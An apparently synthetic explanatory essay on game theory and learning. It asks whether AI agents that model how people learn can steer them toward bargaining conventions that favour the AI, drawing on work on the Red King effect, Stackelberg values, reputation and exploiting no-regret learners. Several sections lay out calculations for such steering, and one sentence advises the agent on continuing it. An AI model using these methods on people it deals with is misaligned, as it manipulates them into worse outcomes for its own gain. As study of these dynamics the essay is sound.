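# Can AI agents that model human learning steer people toward conventions that favor the AI?

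## Why the slower partner often gets the better convention

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, they often settle into a convention, a stable pattern of behavior that each follows because it expects the other to, though another pattern would also have been stable. For example, two drivers who meet every morning at a narrow bridge may settle on the same one always waiting, and a buyer and a supplier may always split the savings from each deal the same way. Many conventions favor one side, and which side depends partly on adaptation speed, or how quickly a party changes its behavior in response to the other.

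An AI agent can adapt faster than the person it deals with, and it can also model how that person learns. Such an agent might be able to steer people toward conventions that favor the agent. Steering here means choosing one's behavior for its effect on what the other party learns, whether or not this harms that party. Speed alone gives little reason to expect success, because in many bargaining situations the faster party gives way first and ends up with the worse convention.

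### A game with demands of 4 and 6

A small version of the Nash demand game, a standard model of bargaining, shows why. Two players divide 10 units. Each demands either 4 or 6 without knowing the other's choice. If the demands total 10 or less, each player gets what it demanded. If both demand 6, both get nothing. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other demands 4 | Other demands 6 |
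|---|---|---|
| Demand 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Demand 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. Here the best response to a demand of 4 is to demand 6, and vice versa. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. This game has two equilibria in fixed demands, which differ in who gets 6 and who gets 4, and these are its two possible conventions. In a third equilibrium both players randomize, but each gets only 4 on average.

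Conceding, by demanding 4, always earns 4. Demanding 6 earns 6 when the other side concedes and nothing otherwise, so if the other side demands 6 in a share q of the rounds, the average is 6(1 − q). Conceding is better when 4 > 6(1 − q), which happens when the other side demands 6 more than one third of the time.

The Stackelberg value, a benchmark for what an agent might gain, is the most a player can get per round by publicly committing to one fixed, possibly randomized, strategy to which the other player best-responds. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) specifies that ties between best responses are broken in the committed player's favor. In the 4-or-6 game the value is 6, because the best response to a constant demand for 6 is to demand 4. Since 6 is also the largest payoff in the table, no more complex scheme can beat commitment here, though in some other games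 one can.

### The Red King effect

Parties can rarely commit in public. More often both learn from experience, and the simplest assumption is that each is a naive learner, which adjusts to the other's past behavior without considering that the other is also adjusting. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) applied this assumption to two species in a mutualism, a partnership that benefits both. They found that the slowly evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. They called this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen hypothesis, the view that coevolution rewards fast evolution.

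Their model uses the replicator equations, under which a strategy spreads when it earns more than its population's average. The same equations also serve as a model of people imitating successful neighbors and of some kinds of individual learning. For the 4-or-6 game, let x be the share of the fast side that demands 6, let y be that share on the slow side, and let the fast side adapt m times as quickly:

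dx/dt = m · x(1 − x)(2 − 6y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 6x)

The last bracket in each line is the extra payoff from demanding 6 instead of 4. It is negative when the other side demands 6 with probability above one third.

If half of each side starts by demanding 6, a demand for 6 earns 3 on average and a demand for 4 earns 4, so both sides drift toward 4. If the fast side adapts twice as quickly, its share demanding 6 falls to one third while 45% of the slow side still demands 6. The slow side then does better by demanding 6 and turns back toward it. The fast side still meets a demand for 6 more than a third of the time, so it keeps moving toward 4. In the end, the slow side always gets 6 and the fast side always gets 4. If both sides adapted at the same speed, their shares would reach one third together, where both demands earn the same, and chance would decide which side got 6.

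The starting mix of demands limits this effect. Against a partner of unlimited speed, the slow side gets its preferred convention from two thirds of all possible starting mixes, compared with one half at equal speeds. From the remaining third, where few on the slow side demand 6 at first, the fast side learns to demand 6 and keeps doing so. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, traces the two-thirds limit to the position of the point where neither side gains by changing.

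O'Connor explains the effect with Thomas Schelling's version of the game of chicken. Two cars race toward each other, and one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other must. Changing slowly has a similar effect over a longer time. In a companion chapter, *The Red King Effect* (2003), Bergstrom and Lachmann describe slow evolution as tying a species' hands, which lets it commit to threats. Slowness also matters for extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one player tries to take most of the gains from cooperation. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) point out in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that extortioners succeed only if they stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their partners do.

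Adaptation speed differs from computation speed. O'Connor discusses a bargaining model by Peyton Young in which groups differ in how much past play their members can consult. Members with a long record change their behavior less readily than those with a short one, who react to brief runs of luck. An AI agent that answers in milliseconds but averages over thousands of past rounds could therefore be the slower partner.

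### Groups of people

Groups of people can adapt at different speeds even when their members are alike. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, observed that members of a small group meet members of a large group more often than the reverse. If the minority is a fifth of the population and people meet at random, 80% of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while 20% of a majority member's encounters are with the minority. The minority therefore adjusts to the majority faster than the majority adjusts to it.

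Bruner simulated a game in which players could demand 4, 5 or 6. When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of runs ended in an even split, and the rest were divided equally between the two unequal conventions. When the minority made up 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with the minority demanding 4 and the majority 6, and fewer than 7% ended with the reverse. Bruner also tried a learning rule under which the same proportion of each group revises its behavior at every step, so that both groups adjust at the same rate. The minority's disadvantage disappeared, which is good evidence that the difference in speed caused it.

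Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the 4-or-6 game with human subjects. Each of their 14 sessions had 100 rounds and eight people, six in a majority group and two in a minority. People played only against members of the other group, so minority members played every round and majority members played about 33 rounds each. Nobody knew that there were groups. Both groups demanded 4 about equally often in the first 20 rounds, but in the last 20 the minority demanded 4 in 69% of its choices and the majority in 50%.

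That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with so few sessions the test had little power, and Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive. The difference is also smaller than the models predict. The payoffs may partly explain this. On average the minority still demanded 6 in 31% of its choices, just under the threshold, so a majority member who demanded 6 could expect about 4.1 per round, hardly more than the safe 4. Some majority members also kept demanding 4 even in sessions where most of the minority had given way, which Mohseni and colleagues suggest could reflect reluctance to take the larger share or dislike of risk. The experiment also varied speed only through the number of rounds of practice, so it did not test a partner that revises its behavior faster after each round, as an AI agent might.

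### When the fast side wins

When the possible demands are 2 and 8, demanding 2 is the better choice only if the other side demands 8 more than three quarters of the time. Both sides start from the same half-and-half mix of demands, so both shift toward 8. The faster side passes three quarters first, which makes 2 the better demand for the slower side, and the faster side gets the better convention.

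Which side wins depends on where the starting mix lies relative to the threshold. For a low demand L and a high demand 10 − L, the threshold is (10 − 2L)/(10 − L), which equals one half when L is 3⅓. From a half-and-half start, the slow side therefore wins when L is above 3⅓, and the fast side wins when L is below it. Bergstrom and Lachmann's game has the same turning point in another form. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the game so that each convention gives 2 to one side and 1 to the other, both sides get 0 if both hold out, and each gets k if both accommodate. The slow side wins from more starting points when k is above 1, and the fast side does when k is below 1. At k = 1 the threshold is one half, and at k = 1.5 it is one third, as in the 4-or-6 game.

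Which side gets the better convention depends on risk aversion as well as monetary stakes, because people who dislike risk give way sooner. O'Connor modeled risk aversion with the utility function 3 ln(x + 1), under which each further unit adds less satisfaction than the one before. With this function, the threshold falls from three quarters to one half in the 2-or-8 game, and from one third to about 17% in the 4-or-6 game. In O'Connor's simulations with demands of 2, 5 and 8, making the players risk-averse shifted a modest advantage from the fast-learning minority to the slow majority. Early expectations can also affect the result. When O'Connor's agents tended to start with high demands toward strangers, the fast side learned to accommodate those demands before the slow side had adjusted.

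An assessor who has misjudged the game can often tell from the first rounds. If both parties start asking for less, the situation resembles the 4-or-6 game and learning faster is a disadvantage, whereas it helps if both start asking for more.

The slower side's advantage affects which convention forms first, and it need not last. Veller and colleagues added rare random changes of strategy to a model with finite populations. In the short run, they found much the same pattern as Bergstrom and Lachmann. Over very long periods, the random changes occasionally move the populations from one convention to the other, and the starting point no longer matters. In games with k above 1, the population that responds more strongly to payoffs loses in the short run but does better in the long run. Shorter generations also make a population faster, but they make no difference in the long run when the random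 changes are rare.

### One slow party facing one fast partner

A person who deals with a single AI agent is in a different position from a population that meets a random mix of partners, because the agent can adapt to that person. Damore and Gore (2011), in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, modeled hosts that each have their own population of fast-evolving symbionts. They found that when the symbionts evolve much faster than the hosts, the outcome is the same as if the host moved first and the symbionts responded. That helps the host in mutualisms and hurts it in antagonisms, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a division game it favors the slow party at either set of stakes, because a host that demands 8 soon has partners that demand 2.

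Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about online platforms and their users in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* If one party updates many times between two updates of the other, the slower party always experiences the results of its choice after the faster one has responded. A person in the slower position can therefore find the better demand by trial and error, without foresight, because demanding 4 for a while earns 4 and demanding 6 earns 6. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who take advantage of a pricing algorithm's immediate reactions by logging off together, so that it registers a shortage, and returning once fares have risen.

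They also showed that a fast party can avoid this role. A platform that can estimate how quickly its users adapt may choose to update more slowly than they do, and learning then naturally arrives at the outcome in which the platform leads. But in one standard prediction problem that they analyze, both the platform and its users do better when the users lead. In the 4-or-6 game, each side would rather lead.

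### An agent that foresees its partner's learning

The Red King effect and its reversal both rest on the assumption that neither side foresees the other's learning. The fast side in the 4-or-6 game concedes because 4 beats an average of 3 in the current round, and it ignores what its concession will teach the other side. A learning-aware agent considers how its own behavior will change what its partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use the term for agents that model each other's learning. Such an agent can influence what its partner learns because, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes, each action adds to the learner's experience and so alters its later responses.

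Suppose a learning-aware agent plays a naive person from the same half-and-half start and demands 6 in every round. The person faces a demand of 6 far more often than one time in three and drifts toward 4. At first the agent earns 3 per round, when conceding would have earned it 4, but once the person has given way it earns 6. The agent gets the slower side's advantage by choice and can still react quickly where that helps, as in the 2-or-8 game, whereas a person who cannot speed up has no such choice. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves a general version of this result. Against a learner whose long-run average is at least that of the best single action in hindsight, a strategic player can secure an average arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, which is 6 in the 4-or-6 game.

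The person can also hold out, and if both do, both get nothing. In a record of play, holding out appears as a party that keeps demanding 6 even though its partner also demands 6 more than a third of the time. A naive learner would gradually stop demanding 6, so persistence is a reason to suspect foresight. It is weak evidence on its own, because some people in the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues demanded 6 from the start and kept doing so even though they earned less by it.

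## Working out what steering can gain and what it costs

An agent that holds out for its preferred convention accepts lower payoffs now for higher payoffs later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better the new convention is, how many rounds of conflict come before it, and how many rounds remain afterwards. The Stackelberg value measures how much the agent can gain, while how the partner learns largely determines how much the agent loses along the way.

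### What commitment can earn

For each action the learner might choose, we find the committed strategies that make that action a best response and pick the one that gives the committed player the highest payoff. The Stackelberg value is the highest of these payoffs across the learner's actions. In the 4-or-6 game, the agent earns at most 4 if it demands 6 too rarely to make the person concede, and 6 if it always demands 6, so the value is 6.

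No payoff in that game is above 6, so a good model of how the person learns might get the agent to its preferred convention sooner, but it cannot get the agent a higher payoff than that convention gives. The same limit applies in any game where the other player is best-responding in the agent's favorite outcome. In the 2-or-8 game, for example, that outcome is 8 against 2, and 2 is the best response to 8.

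In other games, commitment does not achieve the best outcome. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021) uses a simplified duopoly in which two firms choose how much to produce. The table lists the row firm's profit first.

| | Low output | Normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| High output | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Normal output always earns the row firm more than high output, so in the only Nash equilibrium both firms produce the normal amount and earn 13. If the row firm commits to high output, the column firm does better by cutting back, and the row firm earns 15. The column firm is willing to cut back as long as the row firm chooses high output at least half the time, so the row firm can earn slightly more, 15.5, by committing to an even mixture. This is the Stackelberg value. Commitment cannot earn the row firm 16, because a column firm that expects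 normal output will also produce the normal amount.

Steering can earn more than commitment only if there is a gap of this kind, but the gap alone is not enough. A no-regret learner's long-run average payoff at least matches what the best single action in hindsight would have earned. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* also proves that no one can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner if it has only two actions, as the column firm does, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

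The same paper constructs a game with three actions for the learner and a wider gap. The optimizer, the strategic player who plans against the learning rule, earns 2 if it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner that expects Bottom prefers a different action, and the optimizer then loses 2. To keep the learner on Right, the optimizer must play Top half the time and lose 2 each time, so it averages 0. Against some learning rules, the optimizer can do better than this.

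The next table compares these games, along with matching pennies, in which one player wins a unit from the other if their coins match and loses a unit if they differ.

| Game | Payoff in Nash equilibrium | Stackelberg value | Largest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-or-6 demand game | 4 or 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2-or-8 demand game | 2 or 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Duopoly | 13 | 15.5 | 16 |
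| Three-action game | −2 or 0 | 0 | 2 |

### The price of teaching

Strategic teaching means accepting losses now so that a learning partner comes to expect the behavior one prefers and gives way to it. Suppose an AI agent has demanded 4 for 20 rounds while a person has demanded 6, and the person judges the agent by how often it has made each demand. If the agent now demands 6 for n rounds, the share of 6s in its record is n/(20 + n), and the person gives way once this share exceeds one third. The share is exactly one third after 10 rounds, so the agent needs 11.

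The agent earns nothing in those 11 rounds, whereas accepting 4 would have earned it 44. Afterwards it earns 6 per round instead of 4, so it needs 22 rounds to make up the 44. Teaching therefore earns more than accepting 4 throughout only if more than 33 rounds remain when it begins. A person who has seen 200 rounds of 4 instead of 20 learns more slowly, so the conflict lasts 101 rounds and teaching earns more only if more than 303 remain.

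If the agent loses c in each round of conflict compared with the old convention, and gains g in each later round, then n rounds of conflict produce a net gain when more than n(1 + c/g) rounds remain at the start of the conflict. Steering toward a larger gain can take longer to break even. In the 2-or-8 game, the agent loses only 2 per round of conflict and gains 6 per round after it succeeds. But the person gives way only when the agent has demanded 8 in more than three quarters of all rounds so far. After 20 rounds of demanding 2, the agent therefore needs 61 rounds of conflict, and it comes out ahead only if more than 81 rounds remain when the conflict starts.

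People may also give recent rounds more weight. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games*, describe beliefs with a memory parameter γ, where each round counts γ times as much as the one after it. A γ of 1 gives overall frequencies, and a γ of 0 means that only the last round counts. This makes a large difference in the 4-or-6 game:

| Memory parameter γ | Past rounds of 4 | Rounds of conflict | Teaching pays if more than this many rounds remain |
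|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| 1 | 200 | 101 | 303 |
| 0.9 | 20 or 200 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | any | 1 | 3 |

An assessor therefore needs to estimate how the person weighs past interactions, because the length of the shared history can be a poor guide to what steering costs.

In the duopoly, teaching also has a continuing cost. Against a column firm that judges by overall frequencies and has seen 20 rounds of normal output, the row firm must choose high output for 21 rounds, earning 9 per round instead of 13. It can then alternate between high and normal output for an average of 15.5 per round, and comes out ahead if at least 55 rounds remain when it begins teaching. But in any given round, high output earns less than normal output would, and if the row firm stops choosing it, the column firm will eventually return to normal output. In the demand game, the new convention is an equilibrium,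 so the agent has no reason to depart from it once the person has given way.

### Patience and reputation

These calculations count all rounds equally. Economists often use a discount factor δ instead, which makes each round worth δ times the one before. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. In an open-ended relationship, n rounds of conflict followed by 6 in every later round are worth the same as 6δⁿ in every round. The alternative is to accept 4 in every round, so 11 rounds of conflict are worthwhile only if δ is above 0.964, and 101 only if it is above 0.996.

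*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives the classic result on patience. One long-run player faces a sequence of opponents who each play once but see all previous play. The opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the long-run player being a type that always plays its Stackelberg strategy, here the fixed action it would most like to commit to. In any Nash equilibrium, the long-run player's payoff then has a lower bound that approaches its Stackelberg payoff as its discount factor δ approaches 1.

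*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose the long-run player takes the Stackelberg action when opponents thought its probability was below q. By Bayes' rule, the probability they assign to the committed type then rises by a factor of at least 1/q. That probability starts at some value μ and cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most ln μ / ln q times. In the 4-or-6 game, q is the one-third threshold for conceding. If opponents begin with a 1% suspicion that the agent never backs down, there can be at most 4 rounds of conflict, and if they begin with a suspicion of one in a million, there can be at most 12.

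In *Reputation*, Manea (2016) states the guarantee as δᵏu* + (1 − δᵏ)u₀, where k is the maximum number of rounds of conflict, u* is the Stackelberg payoff, and u₀ is the worst payoff from playing the Stackelberg action. In the demand game this is 6δᵏ. At a δ of 0.96, the agent is guaranteed about 5.1 per round if conflict lasts at most four rounds. If it can last eleven, the guarantee falls to 3.8, which is less than the agent would get by conceding.

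People who reason about types can thus give way much sooner than people who count frequencies. But an agent that has demanded 4 even once cannot be the type that always demands 6, so this kind of reputation is easiest to build at the first meeting. The theorem also requires that later opponents see the earlier play. If an agent bargains with each customer in private, it has to give up payoff to teach each one anew.

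Reputations can also be lost over time. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that applies when opponents observe actions imperfectly. If the committed behavior is not part of an equilibrium of the single round, as in the duopoly, the long-run player gains from occasional lapses, which eventually destroy its reputation. This problem does not arise in the 4-or-6 game.

### Teaching a partner that only learns

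Strategic teaching can work even if nobody suspects that the agent is committed. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) models a mixture of adaptive and sophisticated players. Adaptive players become more inclined toward actions that earned high payoffs, or would have if chosen. Sophisticated players use the same learning rule to forecast how adaptive players will respond, and choose their own actions accordingly.

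Schipper asks whether anyone would want to be the adaptive player. Suppose the column firm in the duopoly follows a rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in every game and ignores the row firm's payoffs. If high output were always more profitable for the row firm, then in equilibrium the row firm would produce high output and the column firm low output, and the column firm's rule would have to lead there. The row firm can therefore act as if high output were always more profitable for it, and earn 15 instead of 13. Schipper proves that, averaged over all two-player games with an equilibrium in fixed actions, a player who teaches this way earns at least the Stackelberg payoff from a fixed action, and strictly more than it would by adopting the same kind of learning rule as its opponent.

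The teacher does not need to know its partner's payoffs. If the partner's rule is fixed and uses only a limited number of past rounds, a teacher with a longer memory can learn how the partner responds and then use that knowledge. But a player that works out an equilibrium from the payoffs and then ignores what the other side does cannot be taught. Teaching also gains nothing in games where the same outcome is best for both players and the learner's rule already leads to it. Schipper's results concern very patient players and long-run averages, so they do not show whether 50 rounds are enough.

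People do teach one another. In an experiment reported in *Convergence* (Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, 2012), pairs of students played the same game for 20 rounds and reported in each round what they expected the other to do. In one pair, the column player chose the equilibrium action in seven of the first eight rounds, although another action was the better response to that player's reported expectations. The exception was round 6, when the row player first switched to the equilibrium action. From round 9 on, both played the equilibrium. About half of the pairs in the main experiment reached the equilibrium, and in many of the others one player seemed to try teaching and then give up. Hyndman and colleagues suggest that teachers start by assuming their partner learns quickly and stop when the partner turns out to be slow.

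Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann ran an experiment that varied the costs and benefits of teaching across four games. Each game had two equilibria, and both players preferred the same one. When moving to the better equilibrium raised the row player's payoff by 233% and teaching cost little, row players chose the teaching action against their current beliefs in 38% of rounds. When the gain was 67% and teaching cost three times as much, they did so in 17% of rounds. In the 4-or-6 game, the gain is only 50%.

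### Common errors

One error is to ignore how long the relationship may last. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that players' actions may end a relationship before the long-run player has had time to build a reputation. Teaching can itself drive the person away, because the person, like the agent, earns nothing during the conflict. If each of the 11 rounds carries a 5% chance that the person leaves for good, the agent has a 57% chance of completing them. Its expected long-run average is then at most 3.4, however many rounds remain, which is less than the 4 it could have had by conceding. The sign of this error is that when the relationship ends, the agent's total is still below what it would have earned by conceding.

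Another is to compare the agent's earnings with a Nash equilibrium instead of the Stackelberg value. An agent that averages 15 in the duopoly beats the equilibrium by 2, but this doesn't by itself show skillful modeling, because a program that chose high output in every round would do as well in the long run. Running such a program against the same kind of partner is a simple check. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures an agent by its Stackelberg regret, the total by which it falls short of earning the Stackelberg value in every round. In the 4-or-6 example, this regret is 66 after the 11 rounds of conflict and then stops growing.

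Even the Stackelberg value can be too high a benchmark if the agent faces several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns less than its Stackelberg value. That value is defined for learners who respond to the optimizer by playing a Nash equilibrium among themselves. No-regret learners may instead make correlated choices, which can be worse for the optimizer.

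The person may also be able to teach the agent. Levine and Fudenberg's opponents play only once, so they have no future payoffs to protect. Wolitzky explains that the theorem can fail against a partner who also cares about the future, because that partner may suspect that giving way will bring harsher treatment later. The agent cannot disprove this by holding out, since that shows only how it behaves while the partner resists. In the 4-or-6 game, both sides also have a Stackelberg value of 6, but they cannot both get it because there are only 10 units to divide.

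Suppose that both sides are demanding 6 and the agent considers holding out for one more round before conceding. It gives up 4 by doing so. If this makes the person give way, the agent gains 2 in each of the R rounds that follow, so holding out is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2/R. That threshold is 2% with 100 rounds to follow and 20% with 10. The same calculation applies to the person, so a longer horizon makes steering more attractive to the agent but also gives the person more reason to resist.

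In *Dumbing down rational players*, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) found that the more tenacious teachers in their experiment could reach their favorite outcome at their opponents' expense. An agent that can predict learning won't necessarily be the more tenacious side. If its model predicted that a person would give way after 11 rounds and the person is still demanding 6 after 20, either the model is wrong or the person is teaching too. The agent should then recalculate how much it would lose by continuing to steer, counting only the remaining rounds.

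## Which learners can be made to yield more than commitment would earn

In the duopoly and the three-action game, an optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value, but only against learners that use their record of past rounds in certain ways. An assessor therefore needs to know both the game's payoffs and which guarantees the learner's rule satisfies.

### Regret and mean-based learning

Let u(a, t) be what action a would have earned the learner in round t, given what the other side did in that round, and let aₜ be the action the learner chose. The learner's external regret, or simply its regret, is the gap between the total of the best single action and its own total over T rounds:

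External regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, t) − Σₜ u(aₜ, t)

A no-regret learner's expected external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the other side does, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. Let π be a rule that names these replacements, for example "Mid wherever the learner played Right, and no change elsewhere". Then:

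Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [u(π(aₜ), t) − u(aₜ, t)]

Since π may replace every action with the same one, swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced mean-based learners, which almost never play an action whose record is clearly worse than the best. In a game of T rounds, let U(a, t) be the total that action a would have earned up to round t. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays a with probability at most γ whenever U(a, t) is more than γT below the total of some other action. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

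Many standard algorithms, such as exponential weights, are both no-regret and mean-based. Exponential weights plays each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is the total payoff the action would have earned so far, h is the range of the payoffs, and ε sets the speed of learning. With k actions and a suitable ε, its average regret after T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T), according to Hartline's (2026) review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

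The no-regret guarantee depends on randomness. Hartline shows that a learner who always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far can earn nothing against a suitable sequence of payoffs, while either fixed action would have earned about half the maximum. Every rule without randomness has a similar weakness. In matching pennies, an optimizer who can predict the learner's coin wins every round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. The person in the earlier calculations, who gives way once the agent's share of 6s passes one third, also follows a rule without randomness. That person is mean-based but not no-regret, so theorems about no-regret learners do not apply to them.

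### When commitment is the most an optimizer can earn

The proof that an optimizer can always secure nearly the Stackelberg value makes a small adjustment to the committed strategy. In the duopoly, the row firm's best commitment is an even mixture of high and normal output, which leaves the column firm indifferent between low and normal output. If the row firm instead chooses high output 51% of the time, it earns 15.49 per round rather than 15.5 while the column firm keeps output low, and the column firm earns 0.02 less each time it chooses normal output. If the column firm's total regret is 100 after 100,000 rounds, it can have chosen normal output in at most about 5,000 of them. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* applies this argument to any game in which none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no action can be replaced by a mixture of the others that always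 does at least as well. The optimizer does not need to know which no-regret algorithm it faces.

The paper then proves that the optimizer can get no more than this in three situations.

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so any gain for the learner is a loss for the optimizer. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as it would have by playing the best response to the optimizer's average mix of actions over the whole game. The optimizer therefore does little or no better than if it had publicly committed to that mix.

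Against a no-swap-regret learner, the same reasoning applies to each of the learner's actions separately. If the learner often played Right, and another action would have been clearly better against the optimizer's average play in those rounds, then replacing Right with that action would have gained the learner a lot, and its swap regret would be large. So Right must have been close to a best response, or the learner must have played it rarely. In either case, those rounds can't have raised the optimizer's average payoff much above the Stackelberg value, and the same is true of the learner's other actions.

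A learner with two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. Its only possible replacement rules are always playing the first action, always playing the second, and exchanging the two. The gain from the exchange equals the sum of the gains from the other two, so if both of those are small, the swap regret is small too. This is why the duopoly's 16 cannot be reached against a no-regret column firm.

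### A schedule that beats commitment

A learner with three actions can have no external regret but high swap regret. The table shows the three-action game from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, with the optimizer's payoff first. The learner's payoff for Left against Top is a small positive number in the paper and 0.1 here.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
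| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner who always plays the action with the highest total. After 500 rounds the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. After the switch, Left loses 1 per round and falls to 0 at round 550, while Right stays at 0. Mid gains 1 per round, but because it starts from −500, it doesn't reach 0 until round 1,000.

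| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

The optimizer averages 0.9 per round in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. The learner's total is 0. Playing Mid or Right in every round would also have earned it 0, and playing Left would have earned it −450, so its external regret is 0. But if it had played Mid in the 450 rounds where it played Right, it would have earned 1 in each, so its swap regret is 450.

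The learner earns 0 here, as it does when the optimizer commits to an even mixture and the learner responds with Right. But it misses the chance to profit from the optimizer's long stretch of playing Bottom.

Real mean-based algorithms shift gradually from one action to another, so the optimizer would earn well under 900 over 1,000 rounds, though its average approaches 0.9 per round in much longer games. The optimizer can plan such schedules because a mean-based learner's running totals are almost enough to predict its next choice, but computing the best schedule is hard.

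### How low swap regret protects a learner

In the example, the learner doesn't switch to Mid, which is now its best action, because it still counts Mid's old losses against Top. A no-swap-regret learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it moves to Right at round 551, it starts a new record for Right, and Hartline points out that Mid immediately looks better in that record. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the optimizer then loses 2 in every round it keeps playing Bottom.

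A method by Blum and Mansour turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. It runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy outputs probabilities for the next choice. The method averages these probabilities, with weights chosen so that each copy's weight equals the resulting chance of playing its action. Each copy then receives the round's payoffs multiplied by its weight, so the copy for Right learns what would have been better in the rounds when the learner was likely to play Right. The total swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

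Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves that if an algorithm can incur a swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the whole game. This game is tailored to the algorithm's weakness and gives the optimizer 2ᴺ actions when the learner has N, so the same algorithm may not be exploitable in other games.

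An assessor can calculate swap regret from a record of play and the payoff table by grouping the rounds according to the learner's action and finding the best replacement for each group. Hartline shows that the optimizer's average exceeds the Stackelberg value by at most the learner's average swap regret times a constant C that depends on the game. In the three-action game C is 2, and the example reaches the limit exactly, since twice 450 is 900. If an agent has earned more than this limit, the payoff table must be wrong or incomplete. For example, it may leave out something the learner knows and the assessor does not.

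### Selling to a buyer who learns

The idea of exploiting a no-regret learner came from work on auctions. Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item varies from round to round. The buyer keeps a separate learning record for each value. The problem was practical because earlier work had found that most bidders on the search engine Bing bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning.

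In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller can earn more if, for 600 rounds, it gives the item away whenever the buyer bids 1, and then charges 1 for it.

When the item is worth 1/2, a mean-based buyer gains 1/2 from each free item and later loses 1/2 on each purchase, so its average gain from buying stays positive until the end. When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 from each free item and later loses 3/4 on each purchase, so it stops buying at round 800. The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400 instead of 300. The buyer's total gain is 150, compared with 300 at a constant price of 1/4.

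With more bidding options and carefully timed free and expensive periods, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's value, which is 600 in this example. The same auction works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

A buyer that refuses to bid more than the item is worth is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. Braverman and colleagues describe an auction in which the lowest acceptable bid falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after a third of the rounds. Bidding 1/2 has long worked for the buyer when the item is worth 1, so it keeps paying 1/2 when 1/4 would be enough. The seller earns 350 over 1,200 rounds.

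They also give a learning algorithm against which the seller cannot earn noticeably more than with the best fixed price. The buyer compares its results with those of fixed bids and also with how it would have played if the item had been worth less to it. In the first example, a buyer that values the item at 1/2 would then see that it does better to stop at round 800, as it does when its value is 1/4.

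### Learners with private information

The buyer is a player in a Bayesian game, where the learner has a type that the optimizer does not see, such as its current value for the item. In such a game, low swap regret for each type is not enough to limit the optimizer to what a fixed strategy would earn. In the auction scheme with free items, the buyer has only two options, so at each value its no-regret algorithm is also a no-swap-regret algorithm. The seller still earns more than that limit because the buyer does not compare its behavior across values.

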